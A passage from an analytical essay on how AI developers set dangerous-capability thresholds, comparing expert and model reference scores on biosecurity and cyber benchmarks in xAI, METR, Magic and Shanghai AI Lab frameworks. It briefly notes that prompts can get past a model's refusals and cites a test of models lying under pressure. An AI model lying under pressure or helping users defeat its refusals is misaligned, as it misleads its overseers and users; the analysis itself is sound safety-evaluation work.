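| VCT, multiple-response | 35.4% | Best models as of January 2025 | xAI | Not stated |
| WMDP-Bio | 60.5% | Experts | Shanghai AI Lab | Unclear; the WMDP paper uses GPT-4 as its upper reference |
| WMDP-Chem | 43.3% | Experts | Shanghai AI Lab | Unclear, as above |
| WMDP-Bio | 82.2% | GPT-4 | xAI | Probably a later version of the WMDP paper |
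| WMDP-Cyber | 55.3% | GPT-4 | xAI | Probably a later version of the WMDP paper |
| Cybench, pass@10 | 35% | Leading model of 2024 | xAI | Probably US government testing |

On WMDP-Bio, GPT-4 scores almost 22 points higher than the experts. Two companies could therefore use the same test with reasonable reference scores and still disagree about a model that scores 70%. A company that used the expert score would find the model better than an expert, while one that used GPT-4's score would find it clearly weaker than a model the public has used since 2023.

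The expert scores on WMDP are a poor measure of expertise in the ordinary sense. In early 2024, Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 44.2% on the chemistry questions. It beat the experts on both, though they may not have answered exactly the same questions. This is probably because WMDP covers many specialities. A person who knows one of them thoroughly has to guess at much of the rest, whereas a language model's training data includes a little about all of them.

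A correction for guessing makes this plainer. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the others among four options, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 43.3% then corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers, and 60.5% to knowing about 47%. Scoring below such a baseline is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but a small model was already scoring above it in early 2024.

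### Who the experts were

The Frontier Model Forum lists several conditions that affect a human baseline, including outside resources, time, incentives and the participants' level of expertise. xAI's table includes almost none of this information. It omits how many people took each test, how long they had, what tools they could use and what they were paid, so readers of the framework cannot tell whether a score reflects the participants' skill or how much they rushed.

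The "experts" also differ between benchmarks. LAB-Bench tested PhD-level scientists, while Ivanov, who had less money, used graduate students for BioLP-bench. A more experienced group would probably have scored above the students' 38.4%. A model that reaches that figure has matched an average graduate student, a lower standard than xAI's phrase "average expert" suggests.

Human scores can put two tests on a common scale only if the participants in both were similarly skilled. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, while experts scored 79% and 38%. The model therefore appears to be at about expert level on both tests, and BioLP-bench appears to be about twice as hard. But if BioLP-bench's human participants were weaker than ProtocolQA's, o1-preview was further below true expert level on BioLP-bench than the two-point gap implies, and the tests agree less than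 they seem to.

The VCT baseline of 22.1% is harder to beat than it looks, because SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own subfields and let them use the internet. The score is roughly what a panel would achieve if each question went to a specialist in its subject. A single virologist answering the whole test, as the model has to, would presumably do worse. SecureBio also matched questions to specialists for its newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. On that test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a score of 31% is above the median expert's.

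Giving a model tools can reverse how it compares with experts. When US AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on part of LAB-Bench without tools, the model scored significantly below experts in every category except reading tables. With software tools, it scored above experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. US AISI and UK AISI report both results, so readers can see that the model was below expert level on these questions only when it worked without tools.

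Small samples also make the averages less certain than the decimal places in the table suggest. Suppose ten experts take a test and average 38%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts runs from about 27% to 49%. A model that scores 45% might be better or worse than the typical expert. Finding out would require testing more experts, because running the model again would not narrow this interval.

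### How the format moves the baseline

ProtocolQA shows how much an expert score can depend on the answer format. Experts scored 79% on the original multiple-choice version. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions as open-ended and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, report a median expert score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%.

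A model that scores 50% is therefore far below the experts on the multiple-choice version, but above the median expert and slightly below the consensus on the open-ended version.

Blind guessing explains only part of the drop. If each question had four options, a median expert who knew 42% of the answers and guessed at the rest would have scored about 57%, still 22 points short of 79%. The options must also help in other ways, by letting a scientist recognise the repair or eliminate the other choices. Some of the difference could also come from the people tested, the choice of questions, or strict marking of written answers.

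The 42% and 54% scores differ because they combine the experts' answers differently. A median describes the performance of a typical individual expert. A consensus score usually grades the group's most common answer to each question, as consensus@k does for a model. For a fair comparison, a model's single-answer score should be compared with the experts' median, and its consensus score with the experts' consensus.

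Even a sound baseline leaves open how to express a model's distance from it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* uses the formula

(model score − expert score) / (1 − expert score)

which gives 0 for expert level and 1 for a perfect score. This works well for models above the experts, because it measures how much of the remaining room they have covered. Below the experts it behaves oddly. A model ten points short of the 79% baseline on ProtocolQA gets −0.48, while one ten points short of the 22.1% baseline on the VCT gets −0.13. The second looks closer to expert level, although it answered barely half as many questions correctly as the virologists did.

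### Where the model scores came from

Reference scores from earlier models seem easier to check, since anyone with access can run the model again, but three of xAI's are hard to match with the papers it cites. xAI lists GPT-4 at 82.2% on WMDP-Bio and 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber. The version of the WMDP paper with 4,157 questions reports 81.6% and 51.8%. The most likely explanation is that xAI took its figures from a version with the later, shorter question set. If so, the change of questions alone moved GPT-4's cybersecurity score by 3.5 points, roughly three times the sampling error on a test of that size.

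The 35% for Cybench is harder to trace. xAI cites the Cybench paper, but the best unguided result in that paper's main experiments is 17.5% with one attempt at each task, or 20% with the best of three. Those runs also limited each model to 15 turns per task and kept only the original instructions and the last three exchanges in its context.

xAI's 35% figure probably comes from the American institute, which used Cybench in its tests. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model. Cybench also has 40 challenges.

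If this is the source, xAI's reference was out of date when the company published it, because OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had that year's leading score of 45%. The difference between 35% and 45% is only four of the 40 tasks (18 solved instead of 14), and each score has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. NIST cautions that smaller differences between models may fall within the margins of error.

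The increase from 20% to 35% partly reflects better models, but it may also reflect more attempts and a different scaffold, so reusing a model's score as a reference is risky. A developer that tests its own model under the paper's limits and compares the result with the institute's 35% will make its model look safer than it is.

### Whether a released model is a safe yardstick

Using an earlier model's score as a reference assumes that releasing that model was safe. Usually the evidence is that the model has been available for some time and nothing terrible has happened. That would be informative about common harms such as fraud, but we can learn very little from it about rare catastrophes.

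Suppose five groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a new model doubles that chance to 2%. The probability of a year without a successful attack falls from 95% to 90%. Such a year is almost as likely with the new model as without it, so it is weak evidence that the release was harmless. A thorough evaluation of the reference model would be much better evidence, and the Forum's definition requires a previously evaluated model. A company that chooses a competitor's model only because it is popular has skipped this step.

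A reference model can also become more capable after its release as users discover better prompts and build better tools, sometimes within months. The Forum suggests that developers either leave a margin for this or treat an assessment as valid for a limited time. The same improvements will also be available for the new model, so if both models were judged harmless at launch, that judgment may become outdated for both at the same time.

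The comparison also considers only one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pairing a model that is good at generating ideas but weak on practical details with one that has the opposite strengths. Each might look acceptable when compared with the reference model. The argument that a new model adds little risk weakens further if the reference model's developer withdraws it or improves its safeguards, because the new model could then be the most useful one an attacker can get.

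A threshold based on earlier models' scores can drift upward. If every company allows itself to release a model that scores up to three points above the best one available, each release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the acceptable score may have risen by as much as 30 points without anyone deciding that a 30-point increase was safe. Competition speeds this up, since each company can cite the others' releases. A company could slow the drift by comparing each new model with the last one that received a full evaluation, so that small gains add up across releases until they trigger another full evaluation.

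Expert scores do not rise with each new model, so they give developers a fixed reference for noticing drift in the scores taken from earlier models. But once a developer's models have outscored the experts, it can no longer use expert scores to show that a new model is safe. It can then only compare the new model with earlier ones, whose own safety is in doubt.

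## Setting a threshold below a reference score

After choosing a reference score, a developer must decide how far below it to set the threshold. The gap has to allow for chance variation in test results, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and uncertainty about the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The main public example is xAI's draft Risk Management Framework, published in February 2025, which lists an example threshold and a reference score for each of six tests.

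### xAI's example thresholds

| Test | Example threshold | Reference score | Threshold as a share of the reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 68% | 7.1 |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 79% | 17.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 63% | 29 |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | 52% | 18.4 |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (leading model of 2024) | 86% | 5 |
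| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 90% | 5.3 |

These numbers were not binding. xAI's draft gave each one as an example beside a placeholder, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for the VCT, and left the choice of tests and the final thresholds to a later version. The draft covered only models that xAI had not begun to develop. It also allowed xAI to release a model despite a high risk on one benchmark if the expected benefits outweighed the risk, for example if a model with hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers.

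No common rule explains xAI's six thresholds. They range from 52% to 90% of their reference scores, with gaps of 5 to 29 points. The thresholds are proportionally further below expert scores (52% to 68%) than below model scores (79% to 90%). This could be because an expert's score may mark the level at which danger begins, so a cautious developer stays well below it, whereas an earlier model's score marks a level of ability that the public already has. But xAI gives no reason, and VCT breaks the pattern because its 15% threshold is only 42% of its second reference score, the 35.4% that the best models scored in January 2025. All six thresholds are multiples of five. My guess is that somebody picked a round number that looked comfortably low for each benchmark, though the Cybench threshold is not comfortably low.

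The draft also doesn't explain how any of these scores relates to harm. xAI says it is most concerned with events that cause more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, but it gives no reason to think such an event is acceptably unlikely with a model that scores 14% on the VCT but not with one that scores 16%. This weakness is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company's thresholds and safeguards imply a risk tolerance even if the company never states one, but outsiders have trouble examining an unstated tolerance or noticing when it loosens.

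Even so, a threshold is much easier to judge with a reference score than without one. The same xAI draft gives example thresholds for loss of control without reference scores. One is a rate of lying below 50% on MASK, which tests honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A reader can't tell whether that threshold is demanding or whether every model on the market already meets it.

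### Thresholds for a safeguarded model

xAI intended the six thresholds as a check on safeguards, although they look like rule-out thresholds. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate "only if" the model's scores on the relevant benchmarks fall within the thresholds.

Rule-out thresholds at these levels would have been of little use to xAI, because leading models had already exceeded most of them. GPT-4 scored above both WMDP thresholds, the best models of January 2025 scored more than twice the VCT threshold, and the leading model of 2024 scored above the Cybench threshold. A new frontier model was therefore very unlikely to fall below these thresholds through lack of knowledge. Six months after the draft, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described the model's biology capabilities as well above human expert baselines. Such a model could meet a threshold set below the experts' scores only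 if refusals, filters or unlearning lowered its score.

This makes the thresholds weaker than they appear. Suppose a model knows as much as GPT-4 and would score 82.2% on WMDP-Bio if it answered everything. Its developer trains it to refuse a random share r of the questions, and each refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's score is then

82.2% × (1 − r)

which falls to 65% when r is about 21%. The model could answer almost four in five questions about hazardous biology at full strength and still meet the example threshold. The required rate of refusal is always one minus the threshold's share of the model's unrestricted score, so a model at the reference level would need to refuse only 14% of Cybench tasks and 10% of WMDP-Cyber questions.

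Users can also find ways around a model's refusals. A safeguarded model might score 5% on the VCT because it declines nearly every question, while a user with the right prompt might get it to score 40%. The low score would then show that the model refuses plain requests, but it would be little help in predicting what a skilled attacker could obtain. xAI promised separate adversarial testing by internal and outside teams, but it did not make the thresholds depend on the results. A score is much more informative if testers measure it while trying to defeat the safeguards.

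xAI's table uses one number as both a risk threshold and a safeguard threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting two separate thresholds, which would avoid the confusion. The first is on a measure of risk, such as the capability of the unrestricted model, and the second is on a measure of how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches the first, the developer must meet the second.

### Correcting for guessing

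A share of a reference score is misleading on a multiple-choice test, because part of both scores comes from luck. If a test has four options and a model guesses whenever it does not know, the share of answers it knows is

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

where s is its score. This is the formula for guessing from the comparison of expert baselines, solved for k.

Corrected for guessing, xAI's 65% threshold on WMDP-Bio becomes 53% and GPT-4's 82.2% score becomes 76%. The threshold therefore allows a model about 70% of GPT-4's knowledge, rather than the 79% calculated from the raw scores. On WMDP-Cyber, the 50% threshold becomes 33% and GPT-4's 55.3% score becomes 40%, so the share falls from 90% to 83%. Cybench needs no correction, but if ProtocolQA also has four options per question, its share drops from 63% to 46%.

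After correcting for guessing, the shares still range from 46% to 86%, so guessing doesn't explain the lack of a common rule. But guessing does make the multiple-choice thresholds somewhat stricter than they look. A developer that wants to allow a model three quarters of an expert's knowledge, and multiplies the expert's score by 0.75, will set a stricter threshold than it intended.

The formula assumes that a model without knowledge scores 25%, which is probably too low for WMDP-Bio. A model that exploits the shortcuts *Deep Ignorance* found in the answer options could score about 49%. With 49% as the floor, xAI's threshold corresponds to knowing about 31% of what remains and GPT-4's score to about 65%, so the threshold allows less than half of GPT-4's knowledge. The true share is probably between half and 70%, because some questions with apparent shortcuts are sound and GPT-4 may not have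 exploited every shortcut in the others.

xAI's example threshold of 65% is well below GPT-4's score but above Shanghai AI Lab's expert baseline of 60.5%, so it could be considered strict or lax. Correcting for guessing doesn't settle the question, since it lowers the threshold to 53% and the expert baseline to 47%. A critic could therefore say that xAI's example permits models to exceed human experts, but this is less alarming than it sounds because small models easily beat the experts on this test.

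### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. A model may do well because the selection happened to suit it, and the usual measure of this luck is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. At 30% on Cybench, this comes to about 7 points. xAI's example threshold corresponds to 12 solved tasks and its reference score to 14. The gap between "adequately safe" and "as good as the leading model of 2024" is two tasks, which is less than one standard error.

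| Test | Number of questions | Standard error at the threshold (points) | Gap to the reference (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 13 |
| ProtocolQA | 108, as OpenAI used it | 4.8 | 29 | 6 |
| VCT | 322 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Cybench | 40 | 7.2 | 5 | 0.7 |

WMDP-Cyber is the best comparison with Cybench because its gap, 5.3 points, is almost the same size. Even with only 1,000 questions, WMDP-Cyber would have a standard error of 1.6 points at a score of 50%, less than a third of the gap. A gap of about five points can therefore reflect a real difference in knowledge on WMDP-Cyber but mean little on Cybench.

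On Cybench, a model could meet the threshold by luck. If it would solve 35% of a very large pool of similar tasks, it would still solve 12 or fewer of a random 40, and so meet the threshold, about 31% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to eight tasks, or 20%.

Whether this error matters depends on what the reference represents. If the reference is the leading model of 2024 and that model was harmless, mistakenly clearing another model of the same ability does little harm. Clearing a much stronger model would be more worrying, but a model with a true rate of 45% would score below the 30% threshold only about 4% of the time. If the reference marks the start of danger, as an expert score might, a 31% chance of wrongly clearing a model at that level is far too high. A developer should therefore decide what its reference represents before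 choosing the margin.

A smaller error comes from the randomness of a model's answers. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 40 Cybench tasks, solves four of them half the time and never solves the other 26. On average it solves 12. If the developer repeats the test, the result will typically change by only one task, or 2.5 percentage points, because only four of the outcomes can vary. Repeating the test reduces this error but not the larger one, because more runs on the same 40 tasks don't show how the model would do on different tasks. Reducing the larger error requires a benchmark with more tasks.

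### METR's template for trailing developers

METR wrote its template for companies whose models are well behind the frontier. These models may lack the abilities in question, so the companies can use a threshold below a reference score for its more natural purpose, which is to rule out those abilities when a model scores low.

The template has two tables of blanks. The first covers general ability, with tests such as MMLU for academic knowledge, MATH for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. The second covers abilities closer to specific dangers, and requires scores significantly below those of both human experts and reference models. A model has to score below every number in both tables.

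METR suggests these tests and references for the second table:

| Danger | Test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 79% (experts), 73.1% (o1-preview), 57.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | BioLP-bench | 38.4% (average expert), 33% (o1), 20% (GPT-4o) |
| Cyberattack | eyeballvul, or another test such as Cybench | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus), 13.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
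| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench, or a test of machine-learning engineering | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

By this standard, xAI's example threshold of 20% on BioLP-bench would be too high. It is only about half the expert score, but it equals GPT-4o's score, so it isn't significantly below every reference model's score. A company following METR's rule might choose 10% or 12%.

The rule leaves some room for interpretation because the company also has to choose which reference model to stay below. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions in the general table, METR lists 42.6% for o1 and 7.6% for the smaller o1-mini. A threshold of 25% is far below o1's score but more than three times o1-mini's. METR narrows the choice a little for the general table by asking for scores conservatively below the state of the art in early 2024. This suggests using the strongest models of that period, which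 excludes o1 because it is too recent.

The way METR's reference scores were measured can make a threshold stricter or more lenient. On the two biology tests, o1 and o1-preview were scored with safeguards in place, and refusals may have lowered their scores. This errs on the side of caution, since a threshold set below a lowered score is stricter. The ProtocolQA scores for o1-preview and GPT-4o are consensus@32, which usually raises a score. If a company sets its threshold from these scores but tests its own model with one answer per question, the model can stay below the threshold more easily than it should.

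eyeballvul raises a different difficulty. Its task is to find security flaws in real software, and its score, called F1, combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model finds. The better of METR's two references gets 14.1%. A threshold significantly below that might be 7%, and everything the company wants to distinguish has to fit between 0 and 7%. A harmless model and a moderately capable one could end up a point or two apart.

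### Forecasting when a model will cross

A threshold is more useful if the company knows roughly when its models will reach it. Under the template, the company therefore forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed each score. It discusses these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months and also keeps its chief executive and staff informed.

The usual method is to train several models of increasing size, test each one, and extend the trend. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 28%, 34% and 40% on a test. The score rises by 6 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A threshold of 50% is 10 points above the largest model's score, so the trend reaches it after 10/6 tenfold increases, at about 46 times the largest model's compute.

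Such a forecast is very sensitive to sampling error. On a test with 108 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the true gain across the series could easily be 6 or 18 points rather than the measured 12. If it was 18, a model would need about 13 times the compute of the largest model to cross the threshold, and if it was 6, about 2,000 times. A company could narrow this range by using more questions or more models. The trend may also change, since scores on hard tasks sometimes stay near zero for several model sizes and then rise quickly. I would trust such a forecast to predict whether a company's next training run is likely to cross the threshold, but not to date a crossing three runs away.

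A developer can also include forecast progress in the margin. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, uses an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outruns its safety buffer. METR's template calls for a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. At a gain of 6 points per tenfold increase, a fourfold increase adds about 3.6 points, so the threshold should be at least that far below the level of concern. If progress speeds up, the developer needs a wider margin or more frequent tests.

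METR kept the idea of forecasting in its later work. A template from METR (2025) includes a section on the estimated time until a company's models reach higher tiers of risk.

### Magic's trigger at the frontier

Magic's threshold for fuller evaluations is 50% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the 48.8% that METR's template gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best programming models of mid-2024.

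This would be a poor rule-out threshold, since a model could score 49% and match a leading model. It is easier to defend as a trigger for more work. The policy is meant to spare Magic expensive evaluations until its models are about as strong as those of companies that already run them. Like any comparison with earlier models, this relies on those companies having evaluated their own models properly.

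Magic's policy, as METR quotes it, applies the trigger "at the end of a training run". A model could therefore start a run far below 50% and finish at 70%, and Magic would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after training the stronger model. Stelling and colleagues argue for safety margins for much the same reason, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Magic could have largely avoided this problem with a lower trigger, tests during training, or a compute forecast of the kind in METR's template.

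The number also depends on which problems the company uses. METR's reference score comes from problems dated between 1 April and 1 June 2024, with one attempt at each, but the quoted trigger specifies neither dates nor attempts. Two honest testers could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of 50%. This ambiguity matters less in practice now that models have improved. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 93.5% on LiveCodeBench. Scores on such sites don't always come from the same set of problems, but the choice of problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and a model at 50% is now far behind the leaders.

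### A procedure for setting the number

In this invented example, a company wants to set a rule-out threshold for a laboratory troubleshooting test with 400 four-option questions.

1. **Choose the reference and say what it stands for.** The company uses the median expert, who scores 76%, because it believes that a novice would need something close to expert help to complete dangerous work.

2. **Correct for guessing and choose a safe distance.** A score of 76% means that the median expert knows 68% of the answers. The company decides that a model with three quarters of that knowledge, 51%, could not replace an expert. Converted back into a score, this is about 63%.

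3. **Subtract a margin for sampling error.** With 400 questions, the standard error at 63% is 2.4 points. The company accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true score is 63%, which takes 1.645 standard errors, or 4 points. The threshold falls to 59%.

4. **Subtract a margin for under-elicitation.** The company's earlier models gained up to 6 points in the half-year after release, as users found better prompts and tools. It assumes that the next model will do the same, and arrives at 53%, or 212 correct answers.

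5. **Write down the test.** The company records the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools, the method of marking, whether safeguards are on, and whether a score of exactly 53% counts as crossing.

The choice of three quarters in the second step matters more than all the statistics. If the company had chosen a half, the same procedure would have given a threshold of about 40%. The fraction has to come from an analysis of what an attacker needs and how much partial knowledge would help, since no formula can supply it. This is why Stelling and colleagues want companies to derive their thresholds from models of the risk. A company that cannot justify a single threshold could publish two scores. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a lower score that triggers a reassessment and a higher one that serves as a conservative commitment. METR's template similarly includes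 a score below which the company is confident that a model lacks the capability and an estimate of what a model with the capability would score.

The margin for under-elicitation is the least certain of the subtractions. Six points would have been much too small for Cybench in 2024, when the best published result rose from 20% to 35%, though better models account for part of that rise. A company that has made little effort to get a high score should not expect a margin to make up for it, because it does not know how large the margin would need to be.

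The last step, settling the details of the test, can decide the result. xAI's draft gives the Cybench reference score as pass@10 but doesn't specify the number of attempts for the threshold. A model that always solves six of the 40 tasks and has a 10% chance on each attempt at another 16 would score 19% on average with one attempt per task and about 41% with ten. Whether it passes at a 30% threshold would therefore depend on a detail that the draft omits. The problem is worse for BioLP-bench, because the draft contradicts itself on whether the test is open-ended or multiple-choice. If the developer settles such details only after seeing the scores, it can choose the version of the test that its model passes.

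## Combining several benchmarks into one threshold

A developer that tests a model on several hazard benchmarks has to decide what to do when the results conflict. It can set a threshold on each test and act when a model crosses any of them, or merge the results into one number with one threshold. Shanghai AI Lab took the second approach for biology and chemistry in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

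The lab calls its early-warning thresholds yellow lines. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed that models below a yellow line need only basic testing, while models beyond it need stricter assurance because they may be approaching a red line, where the risk is intolerable. The "45°" stands for the hope that safety will rise in step with capability.

### From test results to a safety score

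The lab turns every result into a percentage for which higher is safer. On a knowledge test the safety score is the model's error rate, so an accuracy of 85% becomes 15. On a refusal test it is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The lab averages these figures for each area of risk, and sets the yellow line at the average that a set of reference scores would produce. A model crosses the line when its own average falls below it. (The report says that most models "exceed" some of the lines, by which it must mean that they fall below them.)

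Protocol troubleshooting has two tests and no refusals:

S = [(100 − BioLP-bench accuracy) + (100 − ProtocolQA accuracy)] / 2

Experts score 38.4% and 79% on these tests, which gives error rates of 61.6% and 21%, and a line of 41.3.

The other two lines combine tests of knowledge with tests of refusal. For biology, the lab combines WMDP-Bio with 510 questions on whether a given protein is toxic and two refusal tests: HarmfulQA, with 297 openly dangerous questions, and SOSBench, with 600 subtler requests. For chemistry, it combines WMDP-Chem with 675 ChemBench questions on toxicity and safety, a test of predicting whether molecules are toxic, and chemistry versions of the two refusal tests.

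| Yellow line | Reference for each test, as a safety score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol troubleshooting | BioLP-bench 61.6, ProtocolQA 21 | 41.3 |
| Biological knowledge | WMDP-Bio 39.5, protein toxicity 20, HarmfulQA 80, SOSBench 80 | 54.9 (published as 55) |
| Chemical knowledge | WMDP-Chem 56.7, ChemBench 20, molecular toxicity 20, HarmfulQA 80, SOSBench 80 | 51.3 |

Plain averages reproduce all three published lines, so every test within a line has the same weight.

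Only four of these eleven reference scores come from people who took the test, and each of the two WMDP scores comes from only two specialists, who worked without outside resources. The lab "preliminarily" set expert performance on the three toxicity tests at 80%, and the four refusal scores are its own minimum requirements. These choices affect the outcome considerably. If the lab had required 60% refusals instead of 80%, the biology line would have been 44.9, and seven of the 18 models it tested, rather than two, would have been on the safe side.

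The assumed expert score of 80% on ChemBench seems to favor the models particularly strongly. The best model scored 47.7%, so every model made far more errors than the hypothetical expert and received a large bonus in its chemistry average.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, updates five other areas of risk, including hacking and self-replication, but has no section on biology and chemistry. It therefore doesn't revise the three lines or compare them with the newer models it covers, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

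### Averaging knowledge with refusals

In an invented example for the biology line, Models A and B both score 80% on the protein test. Model A scores 85% on WMDP-Bio and refuses 95% of the requests in each refusal test. Model B scores 60% on WMDP-Bio and refuses 60% of the requests in each refusal test.

Model A: (15 + 20 + 95 + 95) / 4 ≈ 56

Model B: (40 + 20 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 45

Model A stays on the safe side of the threshold and Model B crosses it, although Model A has more knowledge of hazardous biology. This order is right for a user who sends plain requests and gives up after a refusal, but wrong for one who can get around the refusals. If we drop the refusal tests from both the scores and the threshold, the threshold becomes 29.8. Model A then crosses it with a score of 17.5, and Model B stays on the safe side with a score of 30.

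Like xAI's example thresholds, this composite combines a capability threshold with a check on safeguards, so the single score doesn't show which of the two has failed. Model B's developer could raise its score back above the threshold by training the model to refuse more requests, without changing its capabilities.

The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. Refusals contribute at most 50 points to the biology score, and the threshold is 54.9, so a model that answered every knowledge question correctly would fall below the threshold even if it refused every harmful request. A program that answered at random and refused nothing would get about a quarter of WMDP-Bio and half of the protein questions right, score 31, and trigger an early warning about its biological knowledge.

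Between these extremes, the average refusal rate R that a model needs to stay on the safe side is

R = (219.5 − e₁ − e₂) / 2

where 219.5 is the sum of the four reference scores, and e₁ and e₂ are the model's error rates on the two knowledge tests. OpenAI's o4-mini, with errors of 12.3% and 9%, would have to refuse 99% of harmful requests. A slightly more knowledgeable model could not stay above the line at all. Perhaps a model that strong should always trigger a warning, but the lab's report doesn't argue for such a rule, which simply follows from the weights.

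Even with equal weights, tests whose scores vary more across models have more influence on the average. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio ranged from 71.6% to 87.7% across the 18 models, so this test could separate two models by at most 4 points in the average. Refusals on SOSBench ranged from 12.8% to 95.6%, so that test could separate them by up to 21 points. A model's rank on the biology composite therefore depends largely on how often it refuses, and least on WMDP-Bio, the only one of the tests with a measured expert score.

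### How the 18 models fell

The lab tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Applying its formulas to the published results gives these safety scores for seven of them, with reasoning on for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-3-32b:

| Model | Protocols (line 41.3) | Biology (line 54.9) | Chemistry (line 51.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 49.0, crosses | 51.1, crosses |
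| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.8 | 56.5 | 47.9, crosses |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.8 | 33.8, crosses | 39.8, crosses |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.3 | 52.9, crosses | 48.4, crosses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1 | 40.1, crosses | 38.8, crosses |
| Qwen-3-32b | 59.1 | 21.2, crosses | 35.4, crosses |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 75.7 | 63.6 | 68.1 |

No model crossed the protocol line. Of the 18 models, all except Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8b crossed the line for biological knowledge, and 17 crossed the line for chemical knowledge. One of those 17, o4-mini, crossed by only 0.3 points, and about seven more refusals among the 454 chemical questions in HarmfulQA would have kept it on the safe side.

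Refusals explain much of the chemistry result. Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3% of the openly dangerous chemical questions and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused under 30% of them, compared with about 90% of the biological ones. Developers had evidently put much more effort into refusals for biology.

Llama-3.1-8b has the best score on both knowledge lines because it refuses often and, as a small model, knows less than the others. It got 48% on the protein test, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But Meta publishes the model's weights, and if someone trained it to stop refusing, its biology score would be 20, lower than that of any of the 18 models scored with refusals intact.

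### Why the lab could not rule out the yellow zone

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* says that, for most of these models, the lab cannot rule out the yellow zone, where a developer should add safeguards and control deployment. The wording is cautious because the lab suspects that its tests understated what the models can do, but also doubts that the lines mark a real level of danger.

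The first doubt applies mostly to protocol troubleshooting, where every model scored below the threshold. The lab made little effort at elicitation, asking each question in BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA only once and without elaborate prompting. It acknowledges that with more effort, some models might already have passed the threshold.

Its own results support this. Claude 4 Sonnet can reason step by step before it answers, but the lab tested it only with that mode off. Turning the mode on for Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised accuracy from 28% to 30.3% on BioLP-bench and from 63% to 73.2% on ProtocolQA. The same gains would take Claude 4 Sonnet from 45.8 to 39.5, past the threshold. o4-mini would cross it with eight or nine more correct answers on ProtocolQA, if the test had 108 questions as it did when OpenAI used it.

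The second doubt is that nearly every model crossed the two knowledge lines, including some that are clearly not advanced, and all 18 beat the experts on both parts of WMDP. The lab describes its yellow lines as useful only for preliminary reference and wants detailed threat modelling before anyone sets a more informative threshold. It also notes that multiple-choice questions are a poor match for the problems an attacker faces, that it had no access to more hazardous private tests, and that it ran no experiments on whether people do better with a model's help. Crossing a line is therefore a good reason to investigate a model but only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

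Newer models probably score even worse. Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying framework with the lab, runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a summer 2026 update showed risk indices rising severalfold and several models crossing a key threshold.

### Averaging compared with an any-test rule

Under METR's template for trailing developers, a model crosses the threshold if any one benchmark score exceeds its ceiling. The lab averages the scores instead, and its protocol results show how much this choice matters. If we use the expert scores as ceilings, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both cross under METR's rule, because they scored 45.1% and 44.6% on BioLP-bench, against 38.4% for the experts. Neither crosses under the lab's average, because both scored about 15 points below the experts on ProtocolQA.

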